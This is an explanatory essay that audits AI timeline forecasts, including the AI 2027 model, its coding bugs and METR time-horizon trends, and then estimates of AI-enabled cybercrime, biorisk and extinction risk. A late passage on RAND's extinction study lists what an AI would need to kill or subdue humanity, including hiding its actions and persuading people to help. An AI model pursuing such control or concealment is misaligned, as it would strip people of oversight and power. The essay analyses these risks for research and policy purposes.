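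Cotra spread her probability over the anchors, assumed that better algorithms would gradually lower the requirement, and projected chip prices and spending. Her median date was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

The evolution anchor does very little to narrow down AI timelines. The largest training runs would reach it in about 20 years if they kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

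5 × 10²⁶ × 5^20.5 ≈ 10⁴¹ FLOP

If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach the higher anchor around the end of 2045, at least a decade after growth at that rate must have ended. Even if the growth could continue, the bound would only imply that transformative AI arrives by 2045, and it could arrive in any earlier year. The brain anchor doesn't help much either, since Grok 4 used 500 times as much compute and wasn't transformative. The two anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, or 24 years of fivefold growth.

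Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that such anchors carry no information about dates, because an AI system wouldn't use computation the way a brain does. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He also pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec's failed 1988 forecast that computers would match the brain by about 2010. The objection doesn't refute the upper bound, but it is a good reason not to treat any of the anchors as a best guess. In Cotra's defense, more compute does make more methods work, so faster growth in compute is a reason to expect transformative AI sooner, though not in a particular year.

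### A curve that reaches infinity

By 2025 forecasters could extrapolate a published measure of AI performance, METR's *time horizon*. This is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months since 2024.

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described month by month how AI could become superintelligent during 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. A supplement modeled when the first *superhuman coder* would arrive, defined as a system that can do any coding task the best engineers at the leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

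The simpler of the supplement's two methods extends METR's trend. It starts with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months. In the version that received 45% of the weight, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 45 months. If the first takes T₀ and each later one is shorter than the one before by a fraction α, then n doublings take T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) ÷ α. As n grows, this total approaches T₀ ÷ α, the time at which the horizon becomes infinite.

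Of the two main forecasters, Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, and Nikola Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough. At 167 working hours a month, these horizons are about 16 and 10 doublings from 15 minutes. The table shows how many months those doublings would take, excluding any speedup from AI's help with research.

| Curve and starting horizon | To 1.5 months | To 10 years | To infinity |
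|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time, from 15 minutes | 45 | 73 | never |
| Each doubling 10% shorter, from 15 minutes | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter, from 15 nanoseconds | 44.6 | 44.8 | 45 |

The last row is a *limit test*, which sets one input to an extreme value to see whether the result still makes sense. The computational physicist titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* in June 2025 that T₀ ÷ α doesn't contain the starting horizon. By this formula, a system limited to nanosecond tasks would still reach a horizon of a trillion years before the end of 2029. When a Reddit user ran the published simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

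In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their co-authors argue that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because they think doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable. On their curve, a 15-minute horizon takes 4.5 months to double, so a shorter one should take longer. If the curve starts 36 doublings earlier, at 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling takes about 16 years and the horizon becomes infinite after about 163 years instead of 45 months.

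This reply is reasonable and removes the absurd result. But it also means that the starting horizon and the doubling time can't vary independently, and the published code let them. The limit test therefore revealed a flaw in how the model used its inputs, even if it didn't refute the idea of an accelerating curve.

A more serious problem is that the simulations fixed α at 10%, although they drew the doubling time from a distribution with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, an α of 5% puts the infinite horizon 90 months away, and an α of 15% puts it 30 months away. Lifland later added uncertainty about α. He also tried to estimate it by judging how much harder it is to go from one-hour to four-hour tasks than from one-week to four-week tasks, and his judgments implied an α of about 7%. Comparing the step from one to four weeks with the step from one to four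 years implied about 30%.

4.5 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 64 months; 4.5 ÷ 0.30 = 15 months

One person's intuitions about the same curve thus lead to dates four years apart.

### Running the model backwards

A *backcast* runs a forecasting model on past dates to see whether it reproduces what happened. The AI 2027 model could be backcast because it includes a second source of acceleration, the help that AI gives to AI researchers. The model estimated that research in early 2025 was about 1.1 times as fast as it would have been without AI. In Lifland's version, this multiplier rises to 8.5 by the time a superhuman coder arrives.

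When titotal ran this part of the model back to 2022, it implied that progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution was 3% to 30%. For earlier years the multiplier fell below 1, which would mean AI was slowing researchers down.

The cause was a bug in how the code filled in the values between the two speeds. At the halfway point, it used the geometric mean of the speeds. Lifland had meant to subtract 1 from each speed, take the geometric mean, and then add the 1 back.

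As coded: √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

As intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

With the intended formula, the multiplier approaches 1 in the distant past, as it should. Fixing the bug pushed back the median date of a superhuman coder by nine months. The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 and admitted that it would have found the bug if it had run a backcast before publishing. Other corrections, many prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had a larger effect. Together, the changes moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

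The backcast was less useful for choosing between curves. After the bug was fixed, the accelerating curve matched past horizons much better, and the constant-doubling curve matched the earliest ones worse. The response attributes the accelerating curve's improvement largely to luck and argues that neither result should count for much, because there are few data points and METR's trend combines three benchmarks with different properties. These are fair points, but they also weaken the case for expecting any particular curve to continue.

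Reading the code turned up a different kind of error in the supplement's second and preferred method. This method begins with the date when AI will match the best human score, 1.5, on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The write-up showed an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores. The fit required an assumed ceiling, which the forecasters set at 2.0, and they reported that ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. But all of those ceilings are above 1.5, and with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve would never have reached the target. The simulation didn't use the fitted date, because each forecaster entered their own. The AI Futures Project says the fit informed those judgments, and has since clarified the write-up.

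### Why growth might speed up

The forecasters' main argument for an accelerating curve also relies on the horizon becoming infinite. An AI system that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If such a system will exist at some finite date, the horizon has to become infinite by then, which can't happen with exponential growth. METR made the same argument in its original paper.

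titotal found an infinite horizon implausible, since it seems to mean completing tasks that would take a person forever. Part of this disagreement is about definitions. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people, so an infinite horizon requires only that the AI match people at any length, and some tasks could still be beyond both. If length instead measured the number of steps a task needs, an infinite horizon would be much harder to believe in.

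The argument is sound, but it doesn't show when the curve starts to bend. Horizons could double at a steady rate for ten years and accelerate only near the end. Lifland has a second argument that the bend comes early. He thinks going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialized knowledge, while going from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly takes planning, splitting up work and noticing mistakes. These skills are useful in many long tasks, so an AI that acquires them should improve at all of those tasks at once. His intuition is that this effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months.

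titotal's counterargument is that current models learn from huge numbers of examples, and there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. An amateur may be able to finish a one-week job by following tutorials, but a one-year job takes experience. Both accounts are plausible, and in 2025 nobody had data on tasks long enough to test them.

### Many curves through the same points

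Fitting different curves to METR's data shows how little the data constrains the date. When titotal fitted the accelerating curve, the first doubling took 0.3855 years and α was 8.38%.

0.3855 ÷ 0.0838 = 4.6 years

The horizon on that curve becomes infinite before 2030. A second curve, which also has three adjustable numbers and fits just as closely, reaches a horizon of only a few months by then. titotal then drew six curves, each with a story to justify it, that put the arrival of superhuman coders anywhere from mid-2026 to never. The AI Futures Project said it liked this part of the critique. The steepest curve has since proved wrong, as the group was still forecasting the automation of coding in August 2026.

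A more formal reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, used a statistical model from educational testing, in which each AI model has an ability and each task has a difficulty. It compared four shapes for the growth of ability, and all fitted about equally well. With steady exponential growth, the average date for a 125-year horizon at 50% success is July 2032, and with a curve that gradually accelerates it is December 2029. With a curve that levels off, the horizon almost never reaches 125 years. The reanalysis also tested a curve that becomes infinite at some date, as in AI 2027. The data barely changed the range of dates the analyst had assumed at the start, so they contained almost no information about when, or whether, the horizon becomes infinite.

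The same analysis puts 80% horizons about ten times lower than METR does, since tasks of equal length vary a lot in difficulty and the hard ones lower the average. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it gives 0.8 minutes instead of METR's 15. The analyst writes that this shifts forecasts by no more than about a year, but the results for the exponential curve show a shift of 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030 for a one-month horizon. That is about what one would expect, since a tenfold to twentyfold drop is three to four doublings of about 4.3 months each. The lower horizons are disputed. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons twice as high as METR's, partly by separately treating tasks that no person had been timed on.

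In January 2026 one of the time-horizon paper's main authors published a note on its limits. METR had reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The ends of that interval differ by a factor of 11, or 3.5 doublings, which take about 16 months at 4.5 months per doubling. The choice of growth curve matters far more than this uncertainty. According to the note, the AI Futures Project's next model can put the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, depending on the single parameter that plays the role of α.

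According to the note, horizons also vary by type of work, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen than for software. And doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI can take over, because an AI that fails less often may fail in more complicated ways. The author still defends the long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months, which would bring a horizon of one month in about 2030.

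METR is also running out of tasks long enough to measure time horizons. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates from other benchmarks that Claude Mythos Preview should have a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, but METR's longest task takes 30 hours.

### How the predictions have done

Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) and found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario has AI going from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after the scenario was published.

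21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months; 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months

At 65% of the pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July 2026, newer data had raised the figure to about 75%, which moves the range to August 2027 through December 2028.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's score depends on how they average the predictions. Giving each category of prediction equal weight produces 65%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. They had also expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

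Time horizons grew either about as fast as predicted or a third slower, depending on which curve counts as the prediction. They grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the 2025 model that matches the scenario, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the team's widely shared graph. That curve came from a simplified version of the model with an α of 15%, and a bug made it rise too steeply in 2025. titotal had complained that the graph and the model didn't match, and the mismatch affected the scoring.

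In December 2025 the group replaced its model with the AI Futures Model, in which α has a median of 8%. Its main milestone is the *automated coder*, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the estimated doubling time fell from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. In the simple series, with α at 8%, the shorter doubling time alone moves the infinite horizon from 69 months away to about 53, a change of 16 months, which is about as much as Kokotajlo's median moved.

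In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one is enough, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate. titotal raised similar objections. The group added two methods, one based on revenue and one on *uplift*, meaning how much AI speeds up engineers. The uplift method estimates how fast the gain over working without AI doubles and extrapolates that trend.

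### The November 2026 forecasts

The group's largest revision came from METR's 11-week study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, all of them now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, meaning that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than replace its AI with the best human researchers in the world. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had the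 shortest timeline of them, with even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029.

They calculate that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7-fold. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives the same figure.

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

METR would not be surprised if the total acceleration were anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, which by the same formula puts AI's part between 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold. According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4-fold when the comparison includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't narrow these ranges, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

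The AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup of at least 1.7-fold by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's inputs. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate of the speedup is too high, and Lifland and colleagues mostly concluded that the model was wrong. Someone who had trusted the model until then should also have shifted some belief toward the low end of METR's range. One of Lifland and colleagues' new forecasts has a median of February 2027, but it keeps only the simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speedup, and those come from the same model that failed to predict the speedup.

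Simpler methods, which extend the recent pace of progress, the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does, or the speedups that staff report, give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these inputs come from one company over one short period. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends the acceleration in the simplest way and gets superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Six years earlier, her median for transformative AI was about 2050.

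The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind after checking what they implied. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) starts from an informal poll in which Anthropic staff said AI made them up to 12 times as fast. To get a 1.6-fold speedup in overall progress from AI's help alone, Tadepalli had needed to assume that each researcher worked 7 times as fast. That would mean Anthropic would do better to fire 98% of its researchers than to give up its best AI, a conclusion he doubts its researchers would accept. The 98% fits a rule in which making everyone s times as fast is worth having s² times as many people.

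1 − 1 ÷ 7² ≈ 98%

OpenAI has asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. By the same rule, that is a speedup of about 1.3x.

1 ÷ √0.6 ≈ 1.29

This check is good because it turns an abstract multiplier into a choice that people can judge, but it isn't decisive. OpenAI's question compared new AI with older AI rather than with no AI, so the answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. OpenAI's researchers may also gain less from AI than Anthropic's do.

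Tadepalli calculates that a 1.3-fold speedup per researcher makes overall progress about 1.11 times as fast. He thinks Anthropic has probably also increased its compute for experiments, which METR didn't rule out as a cause. If that compute grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast.

1.11 × 1.24 ≈ 1.4

Together these would explain METR's estimate that includes other companies' models, but not its headline doubling. Tadepalli adds that even a correct estimate is evidence only about automating AI research. Surpassing experts in every other field may require data that faster AI research can't supply.

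Other forecasters are between these positions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and worries that some people are overreacting. Large surveys give much later dates, but their answers depend heavily on wording. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, but the median for full automation of labor was 2116. That 69-year gap is very long, even if companies might take decades to adopt such machines, because adopting them would save so much money. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues also note that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose methods are well calibrated.

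The checks on the AI 2027 model therefore can't be judged by whether they moved its date closer to the truth. The published version's median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027, and the corrected version's was November 2029. If the group is now right that an even more capable system will probably arrive in 2027, the version with the errors was closer. But titotal was right about the bug, the fixed α and the mismatched graph. Finding these errors took arithmetic and 300 lines of public code, whereas the evidence that moved the forecasts in November 2026 was inside Anthropic, and most of it is still secret.

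## How well do the checks work on estimates of the damage AI could do?

Estimating how much harm an AI ability would do is separate from forecasting when AI will reach it. These estimates usually multiply the probability of an event by its cost to get the *expected damage*. A disaster that would cost $100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year has an expected damage of $1 billion a year.

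### Why rare events dominate the average

Many kinds of loss are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large losses are rare but still make up much of the total. In an invented example, one type of attack causes $1 million of damage 1,000 times a year and $10 million of damage 100 times a year. Each tenfold larger loss is ten times rarer, up to a $1 trillion loss once every 1,000 years. Each of the seven sizes of loss contributes the same amount, an average of $1 billion a year.

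7 × $1 billion = $7 billion a year

Someone who doesn't know these frequencies has to estimate the damage from records. About a third of decades would contain no loss above $1 billion, and losses in such a decade would average about $4 billion a year. A decade that included the trillion-dollar disaster would average more than $100 billion a year. Estimates from most decades would therefore be too low, and estimates from a few would be far too high.

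Records also don't show how large a loss can get. If each tenfold larger loss were only five times rarer, each size would add twice as much to the expected damage as the one below it. A trillion-dollar disaster, if that were the largest size counted, would then make up about half of the total, so the estimate would depend mostly on an event that nobody has seen.

### Ten trillion dollars of cybercrime

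The most quoted figure for the cost of cybercrime is $10.5 trillion a year by 2025, which the market research firm Cybersecurity Ventures predicted in 2020. That is about 9% of what the world economy produced in 2025, which was about $117 trillion.

10.5 ÷ 117 ≈ 9%

Cybersecurity Ventures forecast that cybercrime would cost the world $10.5 trillion in 2025. That is more than Germany and Japan together produce in a year, and about $1,280 for every person on Earth. The firm extrapolated the figure from its estimate of $6 trillion for 2021, assuming growth of 15% a year.

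6 × 1.15⁴ ≈ 10.5

Victims report far smaller losses. The FBI's complaint center recorded $16.6 billion for 2024. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it also suffers a quarter of the cybercrime losses, its share of the claimed total would be $2.6 trillion, and victims would be reporting 0.6% of that.

Most victims don't report cybercrime, though. The UK's Office for National Statistics estimated that the authorities in England and Wales hear of 13% of cyber-enabled frauds and 4% of computer misuse incidents, such as viruses and hacked accounts. If the FBI also hears of 4% of losses, the world total is about $1.7 trillion.

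16.6 billion ÷ 0.04 × 4 ≈ 1.7 trillion

That is still six times too low, and the share of dollars reported is probably higher than 4%, since people have more reason to report a large loss than a small one. The gap is even bigger for insured losses. Insurers worldwide collected roughly $15 billion in cyber insurance premiums in 2024 and can't pay out more than that for long, so insured losses are about 700 times smaller than the claim. But this is a weak check, because most victims have no cyber insurance.

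The checks don't rule out the $10.5 trillion figure. Cybersecurity Ventures counts lost productivity, stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, which complaints and insurance claims mostly leave out. Stolen money also changes hands without reducing output by the same amount, so GDP isn't a strict ceiling. But the checks do show that the figure depends on trillions of dollars of unreported indirect costs.

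### How one answer becomes a billion dollars

Much of what is known about cybercrime losses comes from surveys, which give poor estimates when a few victims lose far more than the rest. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) found that one or two answers often account for most of a survey's total. *Good News on Security* (SiliconANGLE, 2012) repeats Florêncio and Herley's example of a survey that asks 5,000 people about their losses and scales the answers up to a population of 200 million, so that each answer stands for 40,000 people.

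200,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 40,000

Every dollar a respondent claims becomes $40,000 in the estimate, so one person who wrongly reports a loss of $25,000 adds $1 billion. In a poll about voting, mistakes tend to cancel out, but here they can't, because nobody can report a negative loss. SecurityWeek's *What do Sex Surveys and Cybercrime Surveys Have in Common?* quotes the two researchers' conclusion that a single lie or transcription error can move the average by any amount.

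Survey estimates could be far off even if every respondent told the truth. Suppose that one person in 100,000 loses $1 million to cybercrime and nobody else loses anything. In a population of 200 million, that makes 2,000 victims and $2 billion in losses. A survey of 5,000 people has a 95% chance of finding no victims, in which case the estimate is zero. If it finds one, the estimate is $40 billion, 20 times too high. The average over many surveys would be right, but no single survey would come close.

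### The 80% claim about ransomware

Claims about AI's part in these crimes can fail in simpler ways. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Two of the researchers worked at MIT Sloan and the other two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

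The exact figure was 2,272 of 2,811 attacks, or 80.83%. The paper also gives the number of attacks by each of eight criminal groups that it labels "AI-enabled".

815 + 548 + 314 + 189 + 155 + 93 + 84 + 74 = 2,272

The paper counted every attack by these eight groups, whether or not AI had any part in it. If a group had used a chatbot once to write an email, all of its attacks over two years went into the total. The result also depends heavily on how individual groups are labelled. If LockBit, the group with 815 attacks, were labelled differently, the share would fall from 81% to 52%. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks, though both spread by ordinary automated code.

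The security researchers Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins ridiculed the paper, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that MIT Sloan took the paper down and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

The withdrawal doesn't show that criminals rarely use AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to do 80 to 90% of the work in a campaign against about 30 organizations. That figure sounds like the withdrawn one, but it measures the share of the work in one campaign, which Anthropic could see being done on its own systems. It doesn't show how common such campaigns are.

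### Expert estimates of an epidemic

Cybercrime leaves records, but for the risk that AI helps somebody start an epidemic, the main evidence is expert opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included heads of leading molecular biology labs and researchers at think tanks. Twenty-seven of the 46 experts had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work, and 78% had a doctorate.

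The survey asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028.

| Assumption | Median expert's probability for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI greatly widens the circle of people with dangerous skills | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening by DNA suppliers | 0.4% |

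We can't tell from history which of the first two numbers is closer to the truth. The chance of going fifty years without such an epidemic is 86% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 47% if it is 1.5%.

0.997⁵⁰ ≈ 0.86; 0.985⁵⁰ ≈ 0.47

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent didn't expect AI to match the virologists on the test until after 2030, but when the researchers ran the test, AI already did. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5%, not 0.3%. Yet when the Institute later surveyed a different group, the median was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader definition that also counted outbreaks costing $1 trillion. Either the later group hadn't taken the test result into account, or people expect more to follow from AI passing a test when they imagine it than after it has happened.

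A trial by the nonprofit Active Site supports the second explanation. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a set of laboratory tasks (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Some could use only the internet, and the others could also use AI models from mid-2025. The table compares the results with forecasts by 77 people.

| Share of novices who succeeded | Internet only | Internet and AI |
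|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone's median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to 5 of 76 people and 4 of 77. If the true success rate with AI were 27%, a result as low as four successes would almost never occur, so the median forecast was clearly too high. But a true rate of 10% would produce four or fewer about one time in ten, so the trial can't rule out that AI helped somewhat. It also doesn't show what today's much stronger models would do.

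The forecasters who saw these results changed their estimates of the epidemic risk very little. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small change is reasonable if most of the risk comes from accidents or from people who are already skilled. Experts had underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated it in the laboratory, so no simple correction, such as doubling their numbers, would have helped both times.

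### From probability to expected deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by the research organization GovAI, multiplies probability by severity. It considers only epidemics started by one person or a very small group. The report estimates that the yearly probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI passed certain thresholds and nobody added safeguards. Both numbers are below the Forecasting Research Institute's, as expected, because they exclude epidemics caused by accidents or states. The two sets of estimates are not independent, because Righetti used a forecasting survey that the Institute helped to run.

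Expected deaths rise by 12,000 a year, which Righetti values at about $100 billion, or $8.3 million per death. Righetti says this just meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Eleven reviewers' own estimates rose from 2,000 expected deaths a year to 8,000. That increase of 6,000 is worth about $50 billion, which would fall short of the threshold.

But these "expected" deaths are medians. Righetti ran a simulation, drawing each input from a range, and reported the median result of 14,000 deaths a year with AI. The 90% range ran from 1,200 to 305,000. If the results form roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their mean is about four times the median.

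ln(305,000 ÷ 1,200) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 1.68; 14,000 × e^(1.68² ÷ 2) ≈ 57,000

The same calculation gives a mean of about 8,000 deaths without AI, so AI would raise the mean by about 49,000 deaths, valued at about $400 billion. A decision based on expected damage should use the mean, and by that measure the scenario is far above the threshold. But the mean depends almost entirely on the worst outcomes, which people know least about.

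### Models that combine expert guesses

The nonprofit SaferAI has built similar models for cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it to nine scenarios. For each scenario, the researchers first use records of past attacks to estimate the damage without AI. They split this estimate into factors such as the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the cost to the victim. They then estimate how much each factor would change if AI reached a given level on measures of ability such as benchmarks.

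That last estimate relies on judgment. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts took part in a *Delphi study*, in which people estimate separately, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise. For the other scenarios, language models took the experts' place, and one human expert looked for implausible values. A simulation combines the individual ranges into a range for the total damage.

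*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends relying on judgment by noting that many AI risks have no precedent and that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert estimates. The comparison makes the AI risk models look somewhat better than they are. Engineers know how often pumps and valves fail, so experts on nuclear plants have to guess only part of the calculation.

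Experts also disagree a lot. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compares two human panels that estimated the same probabilities and finds that they differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, with one panel consistently lower. If an attack has four independent steps that must all succeed, and one panel gives each step a 60% chance while the other gives 43.4%, the attack's overall chance of success is about 13% by the first panel's estimates and 3.5% by the second's.

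0.6⁴ ≈ 13%; 0.434⁴ ≈ 3.5%

The overall estimates differ by a factor of almost four, even before including estimates of the number of attackers or the cost. A panel of simulated experts using Claude Opus 4.1 differed by 12.8 points from the human panel with the higher estimates, less than the two human panels differed from each other, and ranked the tasks in the same order. This makes language models a cheap substitute for a human panel, but it shows only that their estimates resemble people's, which may be wrong. The simulated experts also differed more from the human experts on counts, such as the number of attackers, which are the large, unfamiliar quantities that people estimate worst.

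Weather forecasters have a better way to combine models that disagree. They use *Bayesian model averaging*, which weights each model by how well it has predicted past observations. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cites this method. It could be used to weight the SaferAI models of cyberattacks, since observations of attacks are slowly accumulating, but it can't weight models of a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no past observations to compare them with.

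### Could AI kill everyone?

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the research organization RAND looked for bounds rather than probabilities. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team's starting hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, so a single convincing scenario would refute it. The team asked only whether AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

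Researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Detonating all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs and couldn't irradiate all farmland. For disease, they started with a simple calculation about a pathogen that kills 99.99% of people.

8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000 survivors

A few thousand people could be enough for the species to recover, so even this would fall well short of extinction. But the team thought a combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, and concluded that they could not rule out the scenario. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves.

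The third route was deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change would leave some habitable places, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would not. According to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND considered this a true extinction threat that might disprove its hypothesis, though it was unclear what AI would contribute. Vermeer notes that the world makes a greater mass of plastic each year. That shows that industry could make enough gas, but not that it could do so unnoticed for years, as the plan would require.

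Strictly speaking, the hypothesis is therefore in doubt, although Vermeer's article stresses how hard it would be for an AI to cause extinction. The article lists four things an AI would need: the aim of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. These are partly linked, since an AI that could persuade people to help would also find it easier to gain control of physical systems. RAND gives no overall probability of extinction.

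The bounds also cover only direct killing by these routes. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that a superintelligent AI needn't limit itself to three methods, and that conquerors rarely kill everyone. For example, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam.

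1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.01%

An AI that gained control this way could take as long as it liked to do anything else. The percentage is poor evidence, since a German army was already in the country and the Dutch had been losing for days. But the underlying point holds, because a limit on how many people AI could kill does not limit the chance that people permanently lose power, which is the catastrophe in Carlsmith's estimate. One commenter pointed out that RAND had deliberately limited its question to extinction, and that the critics hadn't named a fourth method.

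### Should extinction probabilities guide policy?

Public estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe span almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei. Some of these people mean extinction, while others mean a collapse of civilization or a loss of control. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has said 10% to 20%, calls such numbers a wild guess.

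Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore these probabilities. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgment, which a forecaster could support with a good track record.

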